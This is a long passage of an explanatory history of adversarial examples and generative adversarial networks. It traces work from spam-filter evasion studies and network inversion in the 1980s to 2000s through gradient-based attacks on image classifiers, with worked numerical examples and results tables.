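# The early history of adversarial examples and their connection to generative adversarial networks

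## Classifiers, adversarial examples and generative adversarial networks

A classifier is a learned function that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of several classes. An adversarial example is an input deliberately constructed to make a classifier give a wrong answer, usually by slightly changing an input that it classifies correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name in December 2013, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, for images they had altered so slightly that a person could hardly see the change, but enough to make a neural network misclassify them.

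A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. One produces artificial data, and the other tries to tell it from real data. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues) introduced the method in June 2014, six months after *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* described adversarial examples. Ian Goodfellow, then a student at the Université de Montréal, co-wrote both papers.

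### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three if the image is in colour. It combines these with its own numbers, called weights, to compute a score for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. Many classifiers also convert the scores into probabilities, and the probability of the chosen class is the classifier's confidence. A neural network computes the scores in layers, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. A classifier can be written as a function *f* that takes *m* input values and returns one of *k* classes.

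The weights come from training. Engineers collect examples with known classes and choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier does on an example. The loss is large for a confident wrong answer and near zero for a confident right one. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the average loss.

At each step, the algorithm uses the gradient to determine which way to move every weight. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone rose slightly. Moving all the weights slightly against their slopes lowers the loss. The standard method of computing the slopes for a neural network is backpropagation, which starts from the loss and works back through the layers towards the input.

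The loss depends on the input as well as on the weights. After training, with the weights fixed, backpropagation can therefore continue past the first layer and compute a slope for every pixel. Together, these slopes form the input gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the input changes the network's output or loss fastest. An attacker can follow it to make the classifier's answer worse. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes an attacker who takes a picture of an airplane, finds the direction in which the probability of "cat" rises, and changes the picture slightly in that direction until the classifier labels it a cat.

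### A worked example

A linear classifier with two input values is enough to show the difference between the two gradients. It multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results to get a score. A positive score means class A, and a negative score means class B. If the weights are (2, −1), the score for the input (0.4, 0.5) is 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the classifier answers A, which we assume is correct.

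The slopes of the score with respect to the weights are the input values, (0.4, 0.5). A training step that adds a tenth of these slopes to the weights changes them to (2.04, −0.95) and raises the score to 0.341, so the changed classifier gives the right answer by a wider margin.

The slopes of the score with respect to the input are the weights, (2, −1). To lower the score, an attacker should therefore reduce the first value and increase the second, moving each against the sign of its weight. Changing each value by 0.15 gives the input (0.25, 0.65) and a score of 0.5 − 0.65 = −0.15, so the unchanged classifier now outputs B.

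The direction matters as much as the size. There are four ways to move both values by 0.15, and only one of them flips the class:

| Change to the two values | New input | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15, +0.15 | (0.25, 0.65) | −0.15 | B |
| −0.15, −0.15 | (0.25, 0.35) | 0.15 | A |
| +0.15, +0.15 | (0.55, 0.65) | 0.45 | A |
| +0.15, −0.15 | (0.55, 0.35) | 0.75 | A |

The attacker's move lowers the score by 0.15 × (2 + 1) = 0.45, which is more than the original margin of 0.3. Any move above 0.1 per value in that direction would exceed that margin.

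The change added to the input, here (−0.15, +0.15), is called the perturbation. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the perturbation with the smallest length in the ordinary geometric sense. By 2018, according to Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), most work instead limited the largest change to any single value. By either measure, the perturbation in the example is large relative to the input of (0.4, 0.5), but an image has hundreds or thousands of values, so a much smaller change to each can have the same effect.

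A linear classifier has the same input gradient everywhere, so an attacker can work out from the weights which direction to move the input, and that direction stays the same however far the input has to move. In a neural network the input gradient varies from point to point, so an attacker may have to recompute it many times along the way.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Researchers have never settled on a single definition of "adversarial example". Goodfellow, who says he coined the term while helping to write the paper with Szegedy, acknowledged in 2018 that it had no standard definition and that its usage had changed since he coined it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses the original, narrow sense of a natural-looking input produced by a small, well-crafted perturbation of a real one. In 2017, OpenAI put forward a broader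 sense that covers any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopted the broader definition because they thought the important thing about such an input is that an adversary supplied it. Goodfellow, a co-author, also prefers this definition and draws two consequences from it. First, mistakes should be judged against the correct answer, for which human perception is only a stand-in, since people also fall for optical illusions. Second, an input that fails to fool the classifier can still be an adversarial example. If only successful attempts counted, every classifier would have a 100% error rate on adversarial examples by definition, and nobody could use them to compare classifiers. Both definitions concern inputs to a trained classifier. Corrupting the data from which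 a classifier learns is a different attack, called poisoning.

The broader sense is the more useful one for a history, but it takes in three rather different things.

The best-known kind of adversarial example is a real input with a small perturbation, as in the worked example. It appeals to researchers because the right answer is hardly in doubt. If the original image shows a lion and the change is imperceptible, the altered image shows a lion too. Goodfellow points out that this lets researchers test a classifier on unlimited new inputs without paying people to label them. He also describes the exercise as a toy game, useful for basic research but not a model of real security problems.

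A fooling image is an image that means nothing to a person but that a classifier assigns to a class with high confidence. It is not an altered version of another image. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced patterns resembling television static that networks labelled as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. A classifier that has to pick one of its classes has no right answer for static, so its mistake is the high confidence rather than the choice of class.

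People also disguise inputs by hand, without optimisation and often without knowing the classifier's weights. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, describe spammers who misspell words that a filter is likely to catch, or who put the whole message inside a picture. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches and crop the video, or re-film it from a television screen, to get past software that looks for copyrighted material. Viewers can see the alteration but do not mind it. Goodfellow photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a state-of-the-art vision model gave the picture only the tag "material". He had deliberately looked for a strange setting, and he counts the photograph as an adversarial example. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, also accept guess-and-check as a way of finding adversarial examples.

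Disguising inputs by hand may well be the most common of the three outside the laboratory. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) presented industry case studies, including phishing pages that a commercial detector recognised poorly, and reported no evidence of attacks that used gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks may exist and that they cannot prove it either way.

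When the history begins depends on how adversarial examples are defined. Biggio and Roli trace the study of attacks on learned classifiers to work on spam filters in 2004, and they note that other researchers had deceived fingerprint readers with fake fingers even earlier. Many papers instead start in 2014, when the result of Szegedy and colleagues became widely known, but Biggio and Roli call this a misconception. Security researchers used the term "evasion attack" for changing an input so that a trained classifier misjudges it. The broader definition counts all of these as adversarial examples. However, the gradient is the interesting part of a comparison with GANs, and misspelling a word to get past a spam filter doesn't involve one.

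### Generative adversarial networks

A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random noise into samples such as images, and a discriminator, which receives either a real item or a generated sample and estimates the probability that it is real. The discriminator is thus a two-class classifier. Training alternates between the two networks. The discriminator's weights are adjusted to separate real items from samples more accurately, and then the generator's weights are adjusted to make the discriminator more likely to classify its samples as real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, each improving because the other does. Ideally, the samples come to follow the same distribution as the real data, and the discriminator can do no better than assign every item a probability of one half. The generator's weights are never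 updated directly from real examples, only through what Goodfellow and colleagues call "gradients flowing through the discriminator".

Training a GAN's generator resembles attacking a classifier. To improve a sample, the training algorithm has to find out how the discriminator's output would change if the sample's pixels changed. This is an input gradient, and backpropagation computes it just as it does for an attacker altering an image. Both procedures use the gradient to change a classifier's input so that the classifier gives the desired output.

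An attacker making an adversarial example changes the pixels themselves and stops once the classifier gives the wrong answer. This search produces one input, and the attacker must repeat it for each new image. In a GAN, the gradient continues past the pixels to the generator's weights, so each training step changes everything the generator produces afterward. Once trained, the generator can produce new samples without further search.

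The classifier's role also differs. An attacker works against a classifier whose weights stay fixed, and needs to find only one weakness. The discriminator in a GAN keeps training, and learns from the images that fool it. This makes it at least possible for the generator to end up producing realistic images rather than ones that merely exploit the discriminator's weaknesses. Goodfellow and colleagues made a similar distinction in the version of their paper for NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where they noted that people had sometimes confused GANs with adversarial examples. Adversarial examples, they wrote, are mainly a tool for analysing networks and "not a mechanism for training a generative model".

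### The image collections

Much of the evidence in both lines of work comes from three public collections of labelled images.

- MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, according to LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*.
- CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, as Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describe it; the UCI Machine Learning Repository notes that its makers developed it in 2009 to evaluate generative models, before it became a standard test for classifiers.
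- ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs, and the version that most of this research used has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes.

Szegedy and colleagues worked with MNIST and ImageNet, and the first GANs trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of faces.

### The historical question

The papers on adversarial examples and GANs share an author, appeared six months apart and use gradients in the same way, but this does not establish that adversarial examples gave rise to GANs. Researchers were using gradients to alter a network's input well before 2013, and "adversarial" is an obvious word for any contest. The question is whether the work on fooling classifiers led to the invention of GANs, or whether the two arose separately and researchers connected them only afterwards, and if so, how.

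## Attacks on spam filters and early vision systems, 2003 to 2012

By 2004, spammers and the engineers who built spam filters had been adapting to each other for years. Filters learned which words were typical of spam, so spammers broke those words up with stray punctuation and added words from ordinary mail. Engineers then rebuilt the filters by hand, and spammers found new tricks. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues wanted to automate the engineers' work. They described the contest as a game between a classifier and an adversary, and worked out a good move for each, given what the other was doing.

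### The cheapest disguise

Dalvi and colleagues studied naive Bayes, the standard method of spam filtering at the time. A naive Bayes filter gives each word a weight based on the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. The weight is positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of legitimate mail. The filter is a linear classifier, which means that it adds up the weights for a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

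Every change to a message costs the spammer something. Added words make it longer, and a milder word in place of "free" makes it a worse advertisement. Suppose that change *i* costs *Wᵢ* and lowers the message's score by *Δᵢ*, and that the message starts out above the threshold by an amount called the gap. The spammer then looks for the set of changes that will

minimise Σ *Wᵢ*, subject to Σ *Δᵢ* ≥ gap,

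and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message earns. If the gap is 3.0, for example, and the two most effective words available lower the score by 1.8 and 1.3, adding both is enough. Finding the best set is a version of the knapsack problem, for which nobody knows a fast exact method, but rounding the weights makes it manageable.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that allows for this behaviour. For each incoming message *x′*, the filter works out which original spam messages *x* would have had *x′* as their cheapest disguise, and adds up their probabilities:

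*P*(*x′* | spam, after disguise) = Σ *P*(*x* | spam), over every *x* that the spammer would send as *x′*.

A message that only just passes the old filter, and passes because of a few unusually innocent words, may now count as probable spam.

Their main test used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to it. The simulated spammer earned 20 units per delivered message. Depending on the version, the spammer could add words at one unit each, add words at a tenth of a unit per character, or replace words with synonyms at one unit each. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages each filter let through when blocking a legitimate message counted ten times as heavily as missing a spam message.

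| Spammer's method | Standard filter | Adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | – |
| Added words, priced per word | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, priced per character | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding about twenty words was enough to get every spam message past the standard filter. The adjusted filter did as well on mail with added words as the standard filter did on unaltered mail. It also made fewer mistakes on legitimate mail, because spammers in this game rarely send undisguised messages, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be legitimate.

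These results depend on assumptions that favor the adjusted filter. The simulated spammer knows every weight in the standard filter but does not know that anyone has adjusted it, and the adjusted filter is built using the spammer's exact costs. The experiment therefore shows how much a filter improves when its designers are right about the spammer, but not that the filter is secure.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for several rounds, with spammers learning a new model of the filter each time. The filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. When spammers overused an innocent word, the next filter stopped treating it as innocent, so they dropped it. The word then became useful again, so they went back to using it.

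### Learning a filter's weak points by queries

A real spammer does not know the filter's weights, so Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, assumed that the attacker could only send test messages to an account behind the filter and see which ones it blocked. The attacker tries to find a message that gets through and is still close to the original spam. This may not require knowing the whole filter.

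The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and turns the first into the second one word at a time. At some step the filter's decision must change. The messages just before and after that step differ by one word, so the attacker learns whether that word's weight is positive or negative. The weights of a linear filter are its input gradient, so an attacker who repeats such tests is measuring the gradient without seeing inside the filter.

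How far this can go depends on the inputs. If they can vary continuously, Lowd and Meek proved that the attacker can estimate all the weights that matter as precisely as desired. With costs that add up across inputs, the cheapest disguise then changes a single input, the one with the largest weight relative to its cost. (An attacker who faces a limit on the change to each value, by contrast, does best to change all of them a little.)

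Words are harder because a message either contains a word or does not. Even deciding whether a particular word can ever affect the filter's answer is NP-complete, which means it belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general method. Lowd and Meek avoided this problem by having the attacker start with a message that passes the filter and treat it as a list of changes to the ideal spam message. The attacker undoes every change that isn't needed to get past the filter, replaces two changes with one wherever possible, and stops when neither step works any more. They proved that the resulting message has at most twice the minimum number of changes, provided all changes count equally.

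They tried the method on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, which is also linear but sets its weights to predict the labels directly. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median disguise took 23 word changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy, and no disguise took more than one and a half times the minimum. However, the attack needed a median of 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. Restricting the attacker to the 1,000 most common words reduced these to about 25,000 and 10,000, but made the disguises slightly longer. In 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against maximum entropy, the attack could not begin, because swapping words in the body of the message did not change how the filter classified it.

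In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many "good words", which a filter associates with legitimate mail, a spammer would have to add to get half of the currently blocked spam through. Building a list of these words is a lot of work to disguise one message, but a spammer can reuse the list many times.

Some obvious ideas worked badly. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers were already using them. Common English words helped, but the attacker needed roughly 850 to 2,100 of them, depending on the filter and on the texts that supplied the words. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reported to the anti-spam industry that adding random or common words was ineffective against naive Bayes. A better method was to choose words that were frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam, which requires no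 access to the filter. Queries improved on this considerably:

| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes: words (queries) | Maximum entropy: words (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess from public texts | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by queries | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Most effective words found by queries | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, but an attacker who could query the filter needed far fewer words to defeat it, because it gave some words much larger weights. Lowd and Meek retrained it with a stronger penalty on large weights. Each attack then needed 60% to 100% more words, though the filter was still easier to fool than naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek expected that reducing the weights further would make the filter less accurate on ordinary mail.

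Lowd and Meek found only one effective defence, which was frequent retraining. They added good words to spam, labelled it as spam and included it in the training data. This was an early instance of adversarial training, which means training a classifier on adversarial examples. Before retraining, the attacks reduced the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and more than 99%. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attacks. Lowd and Meek called the experiment preliminary, and it tested the retrained filters against the same word lists used to create the new training messages. A spammer with a fresh list might do better, so the defence relies on engineers retraining filters faster than spammers can find new words.

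### Training against the worst case

In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained a classifier in advance to withstand the most harmful changes possible, rather than retraining it after an attack. They limited the number of changes instead of assigning each one a penalty. They were concerned with accidents at least as much as attacks, since camera pixels fail and a word that identifies spam in one month's mail may be missing from the next. They did not want to guess which features (input values such as pixels or word counts) would disappear, so they assumed it would be the ones whose loss did the most harm.

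Their classifier is linear, with weights *w* and two classes that they write as *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. Feature *j* contributes *y wⱼ xⱼ* towards the right answer. If an adversary may set *K* features of each example to zero, the most damaging choice is to delete the *K* largest contributions. Let *sᵢ* be their sum for example *i*. Training then chooses the weights that minimise

½‖*w*‖² + *C* Σᵢ max(0, 1 − *yᵢ*(*w*·*xᵢ*) + *sᵢ*).

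The first term keeps the weights small, and *C* sets how much the errors count relative to this term. Without *sᵢ*, this is the objective of a standard linear support vector machine, which penalises an example unless the classifier classifies it correctly with a margin of at least 1.

The extra term favours classifiers that spread their reliance over many features. Suppose three features contribute 2.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to a correct answer. The total is 3, but deleting the largest leaves only 0.6, and the example incurs a loss of 0.4. If each feature contributes 1 instead, the total is the same, but deleting any one of them leaves 2, and there is no loss.

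This is a minimax game, in which one player tries to raise the training loss on the altered examples and the other tries to lower it. The game is unusually easy to solve because the best deletion follows from a simple ranking, and Globerson and Roweis could rewrite the whole problem as a quadratic program, for which standard software finds the optimum.

They tested the method on pairs of MNIST digits that a support vector machine often confused, such as 4 and 9, with only 50 training images per digit. As they removed more pixels from the test images, up to 150 of 784, their classifier's error rose more slowly than the support vector machine's. Because they removed the pixels at random, the experiment is good evidence of robustness to faulty equipment but weaker evidence of robustness to an attacker, who would choose which pixels to remove.

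They did compute the worst deletions for a few images, as an illustration. With the 50 most damaging pixels gone, a 5 resembled a 3, an 8 resembled a 5 and another digit resembled a 7. These pictures, found by exact optimisation, are close to adversarial examples. Unlike the images that Szegedy and colleagues later produced, however, they also look different to a person, because the deletions removed the strokes that distinguish the digits.

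### Prediction games

Spammers mainly want to make money, whereas a minimax game assumes that the adversary wants whatever hurts the classifier most. Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, therefore gave each player its own objective. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, developed the idea further and corrected the 2009 paper's main theorem, after Kanzow found a flaw in its proof.

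The players are a learner and a "data generator". The learner controls the filter's weights *w*. The data generator stands for everyone who sends email, honest or not, and controls how messages change between training and use. Starting from training messages *x₁*, …, *xₙ*, it chooses altered versions *x′₁*, …, *x′ₙ*. In one version of the game, called Nash logistic regression, each player tries to minimise its own cost:

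Learner: Σᵢ *cᵢ* log(1 + exp(−*yᵢ* *w*·*x′ᵢ*)) + (*ρ*/2)‖*w*‖²

Data generator: Σᵢ *dᵢ* log(1 + exp(*w*·*x′ᵢ*)) + (*σ*/2*n*) Σᵢ ‖*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*‖²

Here *yᵢ* is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, and the filter blocks messages with positive scores. The numbers *cᵢ* and *dᵢ* measure how much each message matters to each player. The learner's first term is large when the filter misclassifies the altered messages, and its second term penalizes large weights. The data generator's first term is large when the filter blocks messages of any kind, and its second term penalizes altering them, with *σ* controlling the size of the penalty.

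For a legitimate message, the two players' first terms have the same form, because both players want it to arrive. The game is not minimax, because the players are in conflict only over spam rather than over everything.

Both players move at once, so neither can respond to the other's choice. Brückner and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices at which neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. They wanted the equilibrium to be unique because if the players aim for different equilibria, the resulting pair of choices can be arbitrarily bad for both. When all messages matter equally, *ρσ* ≥ 1 guarantees a unique equilibrium. Roughly, large weights and large alterations must be penalized heavily enough to keep the players from overreacting to each other.

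In experiments with samples of 400 emails, their algorithms reached the same equilibrium from different starting points whenever the condition held. They still did so when *ρσ* was a quarter of the required value, but some runs failed to converge when it was an eighth or a sixteenth.

Simultaneous moves do not suit every application. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer have the learner commit to a filter first and the data generator respond to it. This is closer to an attacker studying a finished classifier. Brückner and colleagues consider this model usually too pessimistic for email, because providers do not publish full details of their filters.

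The data generator alters existing messages, unlike a GAN's generator, which makes new samples from noise. The shared name is not evidence that these games influenced GANs.

### Images made to defeat machines

People also made images to defeat computer vision in this period, mostly without optimisation. The most familiar example is the CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to tell people from programs, typically by asking visitors to type distorted letters. Luis von Ahn and colleagues presented CAPTCHAs in 2003 as a way to use hard AI problems for security. The designers chose the types of distortion by judgement, and a program applied them at random. The website's defenders make the difficult images and the attacker runs the recognition software, which reverses the usual roles.

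Biggio and Roli date the first image spam, which puts the message inside a picture, to 2005. Filter designers responded by storing signatures of known spam pictures and using text recognition to read new ones. Spammers then covered the pictures with random noise much like that in CAPTCHAs. They had to devise the noise and check that people could still read the message, but they did not calculate it from the recogniser's weights. Designers eventually trained classifiers on simple visual properties of the pictures, without reading the words, and the volume of image spam declined.

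In 2010, Thanh-Toan Do and colleagues used optimisation to attack an image-matching method called SIFT. SIFT finds distinctive points in a picture and describes the area around each, so that a search system can recognise a copy even after someone has resized or rotated it. It keeps a point only if the local contrast is high enough. The researchers calculated small changes to the surrounding pixels that would push a point below that limit, making a copied picture harder to match with its original. As in later attacks on neural networks, the changes were small and computed. But a person designed SIFT's rules for finding points, so the target was not a learned classifier.

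Face detectors, by contrast, learned from examples. The common ones looked for typical patterns of light and dark, such as eyes that are darker than the cheeks below them. In CV Dazzle, a 2010 project, the artist Adam Harvey designed make-up and hairstyles that disrupted these patterns and kept software from detecting the face. He designed the looks by hand and did not try to hide them from people, who would find them much more conspicuous than an ordinary face.

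### An organised field without neural networks

By the mid-2000s, attacks on learned classifiers had become a research field. In 2006 Marco Barreno and colleagues published a taxonomy that, according to Biggio and Roli, covered what later work called poisoning and evasion attacks. The taxonomy and its successors also separate attacks that get a particular harmful input through from attacks that make the whole system unusable, for example by making a filter block so much legitimate mail that its owner turns it off. In 2007 NIPS hosted a workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments for computer security, and a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* followed. Researchers at NIPS had therefore been using the word "adversarial" for years when GANs appeared there in 2014.

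Hardly any of this work concerned neural networks, partly because attackers target the systems people use, and spam filters used simpler methods. Lowd and Meek list Bogofilter, CRM114, POPFile, SpamAssassin and SpamBayes as filters that relied on naive Bayes. In vision, neural networks became the dominant method only after one won the ImageNet competition in 2012.

Simple classifiers also suited the mathematics because each word has a fixed effect on the score, unlike in a neural network. Dalvi and colleagues needed these fixed effects to calculate how hard a message would be to disguise, Lowd and Meek needed them for their guarantees, and Globerson and Roweis needed them to rank the features for deletion.

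These methods were hard to extend to even moderately more complicated classifiers. Globerson and Roweis left open how to extend theirs to kernel classifiers, which can draw curved boundaries by comparing inputs through a similarity function. Brückner and colleagues managed an extension, but only by restricting the data generator to combinations of the training messages in the space that the similarity function defines. Turning such a combination back into an actual message can require solving another hard optimisation problem.

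An attacker who needs a good disguise but not the optimal one can avoid most of this by following the input gradient, as security researchers began to do in 2013.

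## Using gradients to search a neural network's inputs, 1986 to 2013

Neural network researchers began following input gradients in 1986, the year David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation as a way to train networks. Williams (1986), in *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error*, observed that backpropagation could also be used to search for a network's input. Given any two of a network's input, weights and output, one can look for the third. Running the network forward gives the output, and training finds the weights. If the weights and the desired output are known, gradient descent can find an input that produces that output, which researchers call network inversion.

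### The procedure

Inversion works as follows:

1. Train the network, then fix its weights.
2. Choose a target output *t* and a starting input *x*.
3. Run the network on *x* and measure how far its outputs *o* are from the target, using the error *E* = ½ Σ (*tₖ* − *oₖ*)².
4. Backpropagate the error to the input layer, which gives the slope of *E* for every input value.
5. Replace *x* with *x* − *η* ∂*E*/∂*x*, where *η* sets the size of the step.
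6. Repeat from step 3 until the error is small enough.

For example, adding a sigmoid function to the linear classifier from the start of this history, with weights (2, −1), turns its score into an output between 0 and 1. The input (0.4, 0.5) has a score of 0.3 and an output of 0.574. If the target is 0, which means class B, the slopes of the error are about (0.281, −0.140), and a step with *η* = 1 moves the input to (0.119, 0.640). The score falls to −0.402 and the output to 0.401, which changes the classification to B.

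A second step moves the input to about (−0.074, 0.736) and lowers the output to 0.292. But if the two values are pixel brightnesses, which must lie between 0 and 1, the first is now invalid. *An Investigation of Feedforward Neural Networks* (Vasconcelos, 1995) describes a version that avoids this by writing each pixel as the sigmoid of a hidden number and applying the gradient steps to the hidden numbers. These can take any value, but the pixels always stay between 0 and 1.

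### Running a network backwards

Williams tried inversion on a very small network similar to NETtalk, which converted English text into speech sounds. His network took three letters at a time as input and produced the sound of the middle one. He trained it on seven words (can, car, con, wan, war, was and won), fixed the weights, and then supplied sounds to see whether inversion could recover their spellings.

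Each possible letter in each position had its own input unit, with a value of 1 if the letter was present and 0 otherwise. Williams started all the units for an unknown letter at the same value, usually 0.1, and made about 50 adjustments with a step size of 0.1. By then the network's output closely matched the target. The inputs were still a mixture of partly active units, so he took the letter with the most active unit in each position as the answer.

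In one test he fixed the outer letters as *c* and *n* and asked for the vowel sound that "con" and "car" share in this data. The search filled in *o*. With *c* and *r* as the outer letters, the same sound gave *a*. He also presented the sounds of a word one after another, so that the search had to revise its earlier results. For "was", the most active letters spelled "wos", which is not one of the seven words, until the final sound changed the *o* to *a*. The search always found the correct vowel once it had the sound needed to determine it.

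Williams warned that the network was small and the problems simple. He also noted that inversion is generally underdetermined, because many inputs can give the same output. One remedy he suggested was to look for the solution nearest to a given starting point. This is almost exactly the problem that Szegedy and colleagues posed in 2013, if the starting point is a correctly classified photograph and the target is a wrong class. Williams did not have this use in mind, and his own searches started from inputs that were not words.

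### Training one network through another

Researchers soon applied inversion to control engineering. *Re: Network Inversion* (Linden, 1992), a short history of the method posted to an online discussion group, lists several of these applications, including planning. If a network has learned to predict what an action will do, a controller can start from a desired result and search backwards for an action that should produce it. Linden, Sebastian Thrun and Knut Möller used this method to track targets and to balance a pole on a moving cart.

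A related method trained a second network, the controller, to choose the actions. The model network takes each action as input and predicts the result. The error in the result passes back through the model to its input, and from there into the controller's weights. Linden attributes versions of this method to Michael Jordan and Rumelhart, to Derrick Nguyen and Bernard Widrow in 1989, and to Paul Werbos.

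A GAN's generator learns through the discriminator in the same way. These systems were not GANs, because the controller learns through a model that predicts what will happen, whereas a discriminator keeps learning to distinguish the generator's outputs from real data. But they show that engineers knew how to train one network through another network 25 years before GANs, and that they learned this without adversarial examples.

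### Digits that were not digits

Alexander Linden and J. Kindermann developed inversion independently of Williams and published the method in 1989 and again in 1990. They worked with multilayer networks, including ones that recognised handwritten digits. They proposed using inversion to examine what a network had learned and to test how reliable the network was, and they noted that the input it found depended on where the search began.

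Linden recalls in his history that inversion easily produced "counterexamples" very near the boundaries between classes. A person could label these correctly and add them to the training data, which would move the boundaries. This is close to what is now called adversarial training, although an input near a boundary may simply be ambiguous, and Linden does not claim that his counterexamples looked like ordinary digits. In 1990, Jenq-Neng Hwang and colleagues developed a similar idea for selecting the examples that would be most useful for a person to label.

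The other failure is closer to the fooling images of 2014. Vasconcelos writes that Linden and Kindermann pointed out in 1989 that a multilayer network could classify completely random patterns as confidently as the best genuine members of a class.

Vasconcelos repeated the experiment in his doctoral thesis at the University of Kent, with networks trained on digits from British postcodes. He filled the input with random black and white pixels and adjusted them until the network recognised a chosen digit. He did this for all ten digits, once with machine-printed training data and once with handwritten data. The results were too deformed for a person to read. He also tried coding white pixels as −1 instead of 0, in case zeros were contributing too little to training, but this made no visible difference.

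He attributed the failure to how such networks divide the space of possible inputs. Each unit in the first layer draws a flat boundary through the space. Training moves these boundaries only until they separate the classes, so it need not place one on the far side of a class. To show this, he trained a network on two clusters of points in a plane and tested it on a grid covering the surrounding area. The network's output was uncertain only for points between the clusters. It assigned nearly all other points to one class or the other with high confidence, including those furthest from any training example.

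### Training with rubbish

This was a practical problem for anyone building a machine to read post. *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*, by Denker, Gardner and colleagues at Bell Laboratories, described a system trained on digits from real American mail. The system rejected a small percentage of images as unclassifiable and made very few errors on the rest. Rejecting an image does little harm because a person can read the envelope, whereas a confident mistake sends the letter to the wrong town.

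In *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*, Bromley and Denker (1993) tried to make a digit recogniser better at rejecting images that were not digits. They added such images, which they called "rubbish", to its training data.

Vasconcelos calls this approach negative training and credits it to Linden and Kindermann. He says the designer can either add an extra output that stands for "none of these" or train all the existing outputs to stay low when the input is rubbish. F. Śmieja and Heinz Mühlenbein proposed the same approach in 1992, and illustrated the need for it with the example of a dog putting its paw on a digit recogniser's drawing board.

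Vasconcelos also measured how well negative training worked, using random patterns as the rubbish. He trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits and tested them on 2,000 other digits and 7,800 handwritten letters. The networks were supposed to reject the letters. A network accepted an image only if its highest output exceeded all the others by a set margin.

| Required margin | Letters rejected: standard | Letters rejected: negative training | Digits read correctly: standard | Digits read correctly: negative training |
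|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 17% | 28% | 89.4% | 87.2% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 36% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| 0.45 | 46% | 56% | 80.8% | 79.4% |
| 0.65 | 64% | 60% | 72.9% | 78.4% |

Negative training helped at most of the margins, but at the highest one it made the network reject fewer letters. When Vasconcelos inverted the retrained network, the images looked slightly more like digits but were still hard to read. He objected that the method protects a network only against rubbish similar to what it was trained on, and that designers rarely know in advance what inputs it will receive.

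The test was severe because many letters look like digits. At a margin of 0.25, the standard network read 288 of the 300 examples of the letter O as zeros. Vasconcelos was also promoting a rival method of his own. He trained on random dots and tested on letters, so his figures provide little evidence of how well the method works when the rubbish resembles the images to be rejected. The objection is still a good one, and it applies with more force to an attacker, who can search for whatever the training set left out.

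Vasconcelos generated his rubbish inputs with a random number generator, so he did not need a gradient. Inversion could find inputs that a network wrongly accepted, and negative training could teach the network to reject a given set of inputs. Linden's suggestion of relabelling counterexamples combined these two methods, but it relied on a person to check each counterexample.

### What a single unit responds to

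Researchers became interested in searching the input again when they began to train networks with many layers. They could see what a first-layer unit had learned by displaying its weights as a picture, but units in higher layers receive their input from other units, so their weights do not form a picture.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, compared several ways to interpret these units. One was activation maximisation, which uses gradient ascent to find the input that makes a chosen unit respond most strongly. If *h*(*x*) is the unit's activation for the input *x*, the search is for

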